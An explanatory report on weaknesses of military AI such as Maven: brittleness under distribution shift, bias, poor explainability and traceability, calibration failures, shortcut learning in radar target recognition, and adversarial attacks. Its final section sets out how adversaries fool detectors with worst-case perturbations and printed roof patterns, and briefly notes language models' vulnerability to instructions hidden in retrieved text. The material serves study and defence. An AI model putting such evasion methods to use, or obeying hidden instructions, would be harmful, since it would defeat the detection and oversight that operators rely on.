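# Traceability, explainability, brittleness and bias in military AI, and how such systems are assured

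## What are these four problems, and why are they safety risks in military use?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need a trained person, such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures, proposing targets, steering drones or drafting plans. Most of it now relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples supplied by engineers, such as rules for telling a truck from a missile launcher. Software built this way has four well-known weaknesses. Brittleness means that its performance can fall sharply when conditions change. Bias means that its errors can fall more heavily on some people, places or objects than on others. Poor explainability means that often nobody can say why it gave a particular output, and poor traceability means that the records may be too thin to reconstruct what happened. Civilian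 software that reads X-rays or sorts job applications has the same weaknesses, but a military system's output may help decide what a missile hits.

### Maven and the kinds of system in use

The US Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The best documented is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the Maven programme from the software platform called Maven Smart System. The programme produces image-recognition models, among much else, and officers see and act on the results on the platform, which was built by the data company Palantir.

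The platform puts many streams of intelligence on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models locate and label objects in live satellite or drone video, a task called object detection, and a yellow box appears on the screen around each possible target. An analyst is supposed to check the label. The user can then pick a detected target, compare the available strike aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the outcome.

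Automatic target recognition is the military term for software that assigns an object in sensor data to a class of target, such as a tank or a ship. It can support an analyst, as in Maven, or run inside a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile targeting", where AI guides the end of an attack by a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its link to the operator. If the link is lost, the operator cannot reject a wrong label.

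A decision-support system is software that combines data and recommends options or targets but leaves the formal decision to a person. Maven Smart System, for example, ranks the weapons available for a strike. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people.

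The newest layer consists of language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text to produce text in reply. An agent is a language model given tools, memory and a goal, which acts over many steps. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a Maven Agent Studio for building such assistants. With Anthropic's model Claude, which joined the platform in late 2024, commanders could generate target lists by type and rank them by importance, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers.)

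Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, and the systems' errors do differ. An analyst can check a wrong yellow box against the picture underneath it, but may have no picture to check when a language model produces a fluent false statement about an enemy unit.

### How a trained model turns an image into a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An image-recognition model turns this grid into a few scores, one for each class of object, through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The chain contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The weights are random at the start of training, and so are the scores. The training program uses thousands of example images that people have labelled by hand. For each example, it measures the error between the model's scores and the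 human label, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds, the weights encode the patterns of edge, texture and shape that go with each label.

Many models convert the raw scores into shares that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$, its share is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model with three classes might produce raw scores of 3 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". These convert to shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the screen shows "launcher, 0.84", where 0.84 is the confidence score. An operator sets a threshold, say 0.7, and the software displays only detections that score above it.

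The formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.84 means an 84 percent chance that the object is a launcher. Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, and engineers have to measure it separately, by checking whether detections scored around 0.84 are correct about 84 times in 100. The shares also cover only the classes on the list, so a milk tanker, which is not listed, still gets shares for launcher, truck and bus. Real detectors usually have some way to return "nothing of interest", but how well that works for milk tankers again depends on the training examples.

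So the data matter as much as the arithmetic. Training data are the labelled examples that set the weights. Test data are labelled examples that the developers hold back to measure performance. Field data are the unlabelled inputs the system receives in use. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) states the general rule that examples representative of the intended use tend to produce a good model, and biased data a biased one. Test data often come from the same collection as the training data, in which case a high test score measures performance on similar images. A difference between the training data and the field data is called distribution shift.

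### Counting errors

Suppose a detector searches 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a missile launcher. It flags 80 of those 100, and it also flags 198 of the 9,900 tiles that contain none. (The figures are invented.)

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Flagged, launcher present | 80 |
| False positive (FP) | Flagged, no launcher | 198 |
| False negative (FN) | Not flagged, launcher present | 20 |
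| True negative (TN) | Not flagged, no launcher | 9,702 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN): share of launchers found | 80% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP): share of flags that are right | 29% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN): share of empty tiles flagged | 2% |

This detector is right on 97.8 percent of tiles, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99 percent. Overall accuracy is not very informative when targets are rare. Precision, the share of flagged boxes that are correct, is more useful to the person looking at a yellow box, and here seven boxes in ten are wrong.

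Precision also depends on where the detector is searching. In a quieter district, with 10 launchers in 10,000 tiles, the same model with the same recall and false-positive rate finds 8 launchers and raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to 4 percent. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more launchers. Choosing the threshold is a military and moral judgement, since a false negative may leave a launcher free to fire and a false positive may send a missile at a milk tanker.

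### The four problems

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when inputs differ from those a model was trained and tested on. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the standard examples of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, and one trained mostly on desert that struggles in jungle. The paper notes that mechanical parts tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas these failures depend on context and are hard to foresee. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by specialists in the Pentagon's AI office, also calls AI algorithms "often surprisingly brittle".

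Bias is systematic error that falls unevenly on particular groups, places, objects or conditions. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found no agreed definition of the term among states or experts. Some use it neutrally for any skew, such as a self-driving car trained in London driving better there than elsewhere, which wrongs nobody. Others keep it for unfair treatment of people, and Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states should do the same, tying the term to characteristics such as race, gender and class. For targeting, there is good reason to start from the wider sense, because errors about objects can also endanger people. In one of Blanchard and Bruun's examples, software that learned what a protected building looks like from Western churches may fail to recognise places of worship elsewhere,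 putting the people inside at risk.

Bias and brittleness overlap. A detector trained in the desert is brittle when it is sent to the jungle. If the same force uses it in both places and it always performs worse in one, that is also a bias against the people who live there.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be told, accurately and usefully, why a system gave an output. Browne and Bailey write that when a system has millions of weights, tracing how an input leads to an output can be functionally impossible. Software can still generate an explanation, for example by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, but it can sound plausible without being faithful.

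Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, model version, settings and human decisions led to an outcome. A system can be traceable without being explainable. For example, a complete log would show that version 4.2 scored a frame at 0.84, that the threshold was 0.7 and that a named officer accepted the detection, but not why the frame scored 0.84.

The four problems are most dangerous in combination, because brittleness and bias produce errors that poor explainability and poor traceability keep people from catching, attributing and correcting. Suppose the detector boxes a milk tanker as a launcher, because dust has changed how it looks (brittleness) or because the training images came from a country with different tankers (bias). The analyst sees only a box and a number, with no explanation to examine, and may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept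 a machine's output without enough checking. If the strike goes ahead and someone later complains, an investigator without records cannot tell whether the model, the threshold, an old map or the analyst was at fault. The developers never receive the frame that their model misclassified, so the next version may well repeat the mistake.

### Why war makes them worse

Military settings differ from civilian ones partly in their physical conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical robot moved from a civilian to a military hospital, where it must cope with scarce bandwidth, delays and an intermittent signal, and its users with unusual stress. War also differs from harsh civilian settings, such as deserts and mines, because an opponent wants the system to fail. An enemy can study a detector for weak spots, camouflage a launcher,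 build decoys or feed in false data, and then change methods once the defenders have retrained the system. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, concludes that autonomous systems in such surroundings are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

Examples are scarce for the cases that matter most. An army may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher, and none that show it under wartime camouflage. Kapusta and colleagues concede that testing can require more data than anyone could feasibly collect, so testers may be unable to evaluate a system sufficiently.

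Feedback is also poor. A bank eventually learns which loans went unpaid, but video taken after an air strike may show that a building is gone without showing who was in it. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a 2019 study by an advisory panel to the Pentagon, warned that predictive systems may have no ground truth, meaning no known correct answer to compare an output with. This affects what anyone can currently claim for Maven. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, reports no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction would not by itself show that the software caused them, but the burden of proof is still on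 those who say accuracy improved.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from settling the question. Wood and colleagues say that some of their descriptions of military systems are educated guesses. Classification also hinders developers. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a senior official told a conference the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

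Time is another constraint on checking. At the same conference, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes around the clock. Many teams worked in parallel, so this average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a given target, but it indicates how much checking the system's users had to fit in. The number of users also grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September of the same year, so a large share of them were new to the system.

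A military mistake can kill people, whereas a retailer can tolerate a few wrong recommendations in a hundred and correct them the next week. One example of a deadly mistake is the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although Klare writes that AI's role in it is unclear.

### The 2020 principles

The Defense Department made official aims of these properties in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI in combat and non-combat use. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the wording:

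- **Responsible:** personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
- **Traceable:** "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", its development and its operation, with "transparent and auditable methodologies", data sources and documentation.
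- **Reliable:** systems have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their lives.
- **Governable:** the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

Explainability has no separate principle. It is closest to the "appropriate understanding" under "traceable", so the official term covers more than record-keeping. Brittleness comes under "reliable", and bias under "equitable". The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the principles, chose "equitable" over "fair" because the department does not want its fights to be fair. It added that "not all bias is bad", since a targeting system should be skewed towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

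The department softened the board's draft in places. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use, but the department dropped the word "outcomes". It also changed the goal from avoiding unintended bias that would harm people to minimising it. Neither text sets a number for how much error is acceptable or how much understanding is enough.

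## Why does a model that passed its tests fail in the field?

The "reliable" principle calls for testing, but a model can legitimately pass its tests and still fail badly in the field, even when its code has no faults and no enemy is trying to deceive it.

### What a test score measures

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. Developers usually draw training and test images from the same source, which a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$ describes. In use, the system meets pairs from another distribution, $Q$. The error rate of a model $f$ on the developers' data is

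$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

and $R_Q(f)$ is the same quantity for the field. Test images give an estimate of $R_P$. Ten times as many images from the same source would make that estimate more precise, but would still give no estimate of $R_Q$. A standard inequality limits how far apart the two can be:

$$|R_Q(f) - R_P(f)| \le \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The right-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event $A$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If every test image shows sand and every field image shows snow, it is 1, and the inequality then allows any field error. Nobody can calculate it before a war, because the field images aren't available yet.

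The two distributions can differ in several ways, which call for different fixes. Sometimes only the inputs change, as with snow or a new sensor, while the right label for any given picture stays the same. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, adds slower causes, such as dirt building up on a lens, as well as updates to the sensor's software. The fix is to collect and label new images.

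Class frequencies can also change while the objects look the same. This happened in the quiet district in the earlier example, where precision fell sharply because launchers were rarer. If engineers know the new frequencies, they can correct for them without new pictures. They multiply the model's share for each class by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the shares to add up to one. If the original shares were well calibrated, the corrected ones will be well calibrated for the new frequencies, but the correction can't make a rare object easier to tell from its surroundings.

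Third, the meaning of a label can change. Before a war, annotators may reasonably label any tank "tank". After a week of fighting, some tanks are wrecks, and an officer looking for targets needs the software to distinguish them from working tanks. The same picture now has a different correct label, so someone has to relabel the old images as well as collect new ones. A war tends to bring all three changes at once.

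A small calculation shows how an average conceals the first kind. Suppose a detector is right on 95 percent of images in clear weather and 50 percent in snow. The test set is nine-tenths clear weather, but the winter campaign is seven-tenths snow:

$$\text{Test: } 0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 50 = 90.5\%$$

$$\text{Field: } 0.3 \times 95 + 0.7 \times 50 = 63.5\%$$

The model and its performance in each kind of weather are the same in both lines. If the testers had reported the 95 and 50 percent figures separately, a commander could have calculated the second line before winter. But separate results only help with conditions the testers included. If the test set had contained no snow, they would have reported 95 percent and had no reason to suspect that performance would fall to 50 percent in snow.

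The Pentagon's usual scale for judging whether a technology is ready, Technology Readiness Levels, has the same gap. It runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey point out that a model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A single successful demonstration tests the model in only one of the settings where it may have to work.

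### When the background gives the answer away

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the label in the data but isn't part of the object. Radar research has documented this well. Nothing in training prevents it, because the program adjusts the weights towards whatever reduces the error. In an often-told but unverified story, whose details vary, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network does very well until someone notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so it has learned to recognize the weather.

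Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. The surrounding ground appears as speckle, which engineers call clutter. The main public benchmark for recognising vehicles in such images is MSTAR, which the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It contains images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank, on flat grassland. In the standard test, networks train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then classify images taken at 15 degrees with about 99 percent accuracy.

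How much of that score comes from the grass? Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter and measured what each region contributed to the network's raw score for the correct class. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Let $g$ be the score when only the listed regions are visible and noise fills the rest. With $C$ for clutter, $V$ for vehicle and $S$ for shadow, the contribution of the clutter is

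$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}[g(C) - g(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[g(CV) - g(V)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[g(CS) - g(S)] + \tfrac{1}{3}[g(CVS) - g(VS)]$$

The first bracket is what the clutter adds on its own, and the last is what it adds when the vehicle and the shadow are already visible. Averaging over all the combinations matters because the regions interact. For instance, a network may use the brightness of the ground to interpret the brightness of the vehicle.

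Clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of the total contribution across eight networks, and for more than the vehicle in four of them. The most accurate network, which classified 98.2 percent of the test images correctly, drew half of its score from clutter and about a quarter from the vehicle.

A network could use the grass around a tank to identify it. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varied from class to class, and in nearly the same way in the training and test images, so learning the ratio could improve a network's performance on both. When they randomly rescaled the brightness of the ground to remove this clue, the ground contributed less to the networks' classifications, but the larger networks still used its texture. Even on flat grassland, vegetation varies in height, density and moisture, all of which affect the echo.

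*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) is a follow-up that tested whether newer data had removed the problem. Shaya trained a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, on whole images, on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside a square around the vehicle blacked out. The experiment used both MSTAR and the much larger ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In one of ATRNet-STAR's official tests, the network trains on scenes of sandstone and bare soil and then has to classify vehicles among factories, city streets and woodland.

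| Input to the network (accuracy in %) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing at random | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the MSTAR background figure, Shaya blacked out all but a frame 16 pixels wide, and the network still identified the missing vehicle nearly three times in four. This shows that the clutter contains information about which vehicle was there. It doesn't by itself show that a network given the whole image would use that information, because each row of the table comes from a separately trained network. The last column is better evidence that it would. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the network given the background must have been relying on it, and this made it less accurate.

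The shortcut explains only part of the collapse, however. The whole-image network scored 96.8 percent on fresh images from its training scenes. It lost 74 points on new scenes, and hiding the background recovered 8 of them. The background may account for more of the loss than that, because the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, which left a good deal of ground in view. But the vehicle's own radar signature, or what the network had learned of it, evidently didn't generalize well either, so removing every trace of background would still leave the system brittle.

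### Maven outside the desert

The public evidence from the field is rougher and mostly about Maven. Nearly all of it traces back to one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, so the various accounts shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on evaluations in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and about 30 percent in snow. Later retellings, such as the summary of the Bloomberg report in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, refer to "objects" in general. None of the accounts gives the number of images, the share taken in snow, or a definition of "correctly identified", which could mean recall, precision or something else. The figures are good evidence that Maven was worse than the soldiers at that task at that time, but they are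 a poor guide to how much worse it would be elsewhere.

According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), early versions of the software tested in Somalia in 2017 labelled clouds as flying school buses. A year later in Afghanistan, the software mistook rocks for buildings and trees for people. Models later reached success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan, but the same models dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

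Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022 the models couldn't recognise tanks or anything in snow, and couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell again, to between 10 and 30 percent. The Americans then gathered satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, sent them to the companies that supplied the models, and had the models retrained, after which the scores began to recover.

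Retraining wouldn't have helped much if tanks in snow were simply too hard for this kind of software, so a good part of the failure must have come from the mismatch between the training data and the field. But retraining took time, and the first days of the war mattered a great deal. Even with retrained models, Maven was still making ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined long after it arrived in Ukraine, according to the review. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts about 1,000 false detections to dismiss.

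Maven's builders told Manson that accuracy on a single image was the wrong way to compare the software with people, because its job was to search far more ground than people could and find candidates for them to check. One test on drone video gives this some support, since the software took less than a second to notice a shepherd whom an analyst had needed 40 seconds to see. But the approach depends on people having time to check the candidates, and a thousand false boxes use up that time. The team also found it hard to say whether the software was better or worse than people in general, because it had no baseline for human performance. Such baselines are rare, though the corps's 84 percent is one.

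In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, still treated the 60 and 84 percent figures as the most recent public test data. They write that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. The Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of Maven in February 2026, but its own *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists that report as classified. The suppliers have presumably replaced the tested models several times, so the old figures don't support a claim that Maven is 60 percent accurate today, or that it is more accurate than that.

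Manson reports mixed results from more recent work. From 2023 the programme collected a very large number of images of Chinese ships, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer at least some of the time. But in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones described in the book, partly for organisational reasons such as late deliveries and rivalry between suppliers. At sea, a splash of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

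### Confident and wrong

An error does less harm if the software's output shows low confidence, but one experimental Air Force targeting program showed high confidence even when it was usually wrong. The news site Defense One first reported the case in 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program worked on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", he said, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent.

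The case has become a standard example, and retellings have exaggerated it. Military Times writes that the system scored 25 percent "in real conditions", whereas the first report describes an experiment in which the data changed. The evidence is one general's approximate spoken account, with no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

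Shaya's radar experiments suggest how much a change of angle alone can reduce accuracy. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, taken at one or more angles, and then tested on images from a new angle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. A change of angle alone could therefore quite plausibly cause a fall as steep as the one Simpson described, although his program may have used a different kind of sensor.

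The 90 percent is a failure of calibration. To measure calibration, testers sort a model's detections into bins by confidence score and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the bin that was right and $\text{conf}_b$ is its average confidence. For an invented model with 1,000 detections:

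| Bin | Detections | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Low | 200 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The error is $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.07$, so the stated confidence is off by 7 percentage points on average. The Air Force experiment, treated as a single bin, has an error of $|0.25 - 0.90| = 0.65$.

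A model can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. A program that gave every missile a confidence of 0.25 and was right a quarter of the time would have a calibration error of zero. It would be a poor detector, but a threshold of 0.7 would keep all of its guesses off the screen. With Simpson's program, the same threshold would probably have let most of the wrong answers through.

Overconfidence follows fairly naturally from the arithmetic. Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for launcher, truck and bus gave the launcher a share of 0.84. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 raises that share to 0.98. The ranking doesn't change, so the model is right exactly as often as before, but its confidence is much higher. Training encourages this because, once a model gets a training image right, pushing the scores further apart still reduces its measured error. And no step in ordinary training lowers the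 scores for kinds of image that the training set doesn't contain.

Engineers can undo some of this by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. Dividing by 2 would bring the 0.98 back to 0.84. But the held-out images usually come from $P$ too, so a constant that corrects the scores for oblique views in clear weather may be far too small for overhead views. The calibration error that testers report has the same limitation as their accuracy figures. Other safeguards try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly.

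A gap in the training data can do more harm when the rest of the data is good. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network had images of 30 vehicle types from the angle used in the test, but images of the other 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised 9 percent of the vehicles in those 10 types, compared with 22 percent when no type had images from the test angle. It assigned about nine in ten of their images to one of the 30 familiar types, apparently because it had learned to associate the test angle only with those types. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, though the experiment counted labels and didn't report confidence scores. The network was right 69 percent of the time on the familiar types, so it would seem to a user to be working. An army could face the same problem if it has plenty of pictures of its own vehicles from every side but only a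 few old ones of the enemy's newest launcher.

### Do bigger models and more data solve it?

An obvious objection is that these problems apply only to small models trained on little data. Engineers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, and fine-tune it on the task. Because such a network has been trained on a much wider range of images, it should rely less on shortcuts.

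Pretraining on ordinary photographs raised the MSTAR score of ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of the networks that Li and colleagues tested, from 55 percent to 98 percent. It also reduced the network's reliance on clutter, but the network still drew half of its score from clutter. Clutter outweighed the vehicle only in the four largest of the eight networks. Those four had all been pretrained on photographs and the smaller ones had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't support the idea that larger networks rely less on clutter.

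Shaya tested the reply more directly with SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole images it did as well as ConvNeXt-Small, which had been pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 6 points higher than ConvNeXt-Small on MSTAR and 4 points higher on ATRNet-STAR, so it had learned more from the background. In new scenes SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent and ConvNeXt-Small 22.8 percent, both far below their scores in familiar scenes. It is uncertain which of the two is better in new scenes, because the official ATRNet-STAR results put SARATR-X slightly ahead of a similar network. The best official result of this type in new scenes was 33.6 percent. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that pretraining a network to fill in hidden parts of radar images, as was done with SARATR-X, teaches it a lot about terrain.

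This result comes from one foundation model with one training recipe, on radar images only, and the model is small by 2026 standards. A much larger model, or one for aerial photographs or infrared, might well behave differently. The result does refute the general claim that pretraining on the right kind of sensor removes the problem. A buyer could miss the problem because both networks had the same score on the standard benchmark. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025), by Lindelauf and Meerveld, who lead data-science work for the Dutch defence ministry, still listed the real-world performance of target-identification models under changing data as an open question.

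Adding more data is a better remedy than building bigger models, provided the data match the conditions in the field. Snow images helped in Ukraine, where more desert images presumably would not have. In Shaya's angle experiments, spreading a fixed number of images over more angles brought no gain, and adding a distant angle could do harm because it left fewer images from the angle closest to the test. Training at 30 degrees gave 71 percent at 45 degrees, while splitting the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 64 percent. Shaya did not test whether many more images at every angle would change the result.

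The right data are also expensive and sometimes don't exist. A single Maven model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and Manson told The Wire China that the agency now overseeing part of the programme has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. When the team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were erased after every mission. Artificial images can fill some gaps, but they differ from real ones, so a model trained on them faces another distribution shift. Accuracy on Chinese ships is still not "where anyone would want it to be", despite years of preparation and what Manson calls an enormous amount of data. Those ships can at least be photographed in peacetime, whereas the burnt-out tanks that confused the models in Ukraine existed in quantity only once the war had started.

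## How can an adversary exploit these weaknesses?

The failures in Ukraine and Afghanistan and in the radar experiments were unintended, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which a model fails and create them on purpose. A test score is a poor guide to this risk because it is an average over images that nobody chose for their difficulty.

### Average and worst-case error

Suppose an attacker can change an image $x$ to $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ comes from a set $\Delta$ of possible changes. The set might contain every change too faint for a person to notice, or any change at all within one small patch. If $\ell$ measures the model's error on one image, an ordinary test estimates the average of $\ell(f(x), y)$. The quantity that matters against an attacker is

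$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Bigr]$$

An adversary can design inputs that force a model to give a wrong output, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls adversarial examples. When the attacker picks the most damaging change for each image, the average error can be very high, even for a model whose ordinary error is close to zero.

An invented example shows why a network can withstand random noise but fail against deliberate changes. Suppose the raw score for "launcher" is 2 points higher than for "truck" in an image of 10,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one pixel shifts that lead by 0.0002. Random changes mostly cancel out, so changing every pixel typically shifts the lead by about 0.02. If an adversary chooses every change to reduce the lead, it falls by 2, to zero. Real networks aren't simple sums, but they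 often behave roughly like one when the changes are small. A tester who added random noise to thousands of images would probably never see the problem.

Attacks differ in where the attacker intervenes. A digital attack alters the image file after the camera has produced it, which requires access to the computers that carry it. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that an enemy with that access could probably do something worse than adjust pixels. A physical attack alters the scene itself, for instance with a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. A training-time attack alters the examples from which the model learns, possibly years before anyone uses it. (Language models have a further weakness, to malicious instructions hidden in text they retrieve.)

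### Printed patterns seen from the air

Physical attacks are the easiest to imagine on a battlefield, and two field tests on vehicles reached opposite results. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed colour patterns to hide cars from a detector they knew completely. They also had several hundred photographs of the test street and car park. They put the printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone.

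| Position of the pattern | Filmed from | Fall in average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | Balcony, 40 m | 66–80% |
| On the ground around the car | Balcony, 40 m | 25–57% |
| On the roof | Drone, 60 m | 25–79% |

One car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.29, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer display it. A car that had scored 0.9 would still be displayed after a 25 percent fall, which would leave its score at about 0.68. The result depended heavily on the car and the light.

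The field test also had no control with random patterns. Du and colleagues did include one in their digital test, where they pasted patterns into images. Random patterns cut scores there by 22 to 51 percent, so part of the effect on the street may have come from covering the roof. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital test and also measured mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. It was 56 percent without a pattern, 20 percent with a random one on the roof and 6 percent with a designed one. Woo and Lee credit the drop mainly to the design, but by this measure the random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points. Their other measure, the average fall in score, supports their view better, at 73 percent for the designed pattern and 29 percent for the random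 one. Their physical results are Du and colleagues' 2021 measurements, not a second field test.

Both papers simulated bad weather rather than testing in it. In simulated snow, rain and fog, Du and colleagues' roof pattern cut scores by 62 percent, compared with 71 percent without the weather effects. In Woo and Lee's experiment, similar simulated weather reduced the detector's precision from 56 to 34 percent even without a pattern, so bad weather hinders the defender as well.

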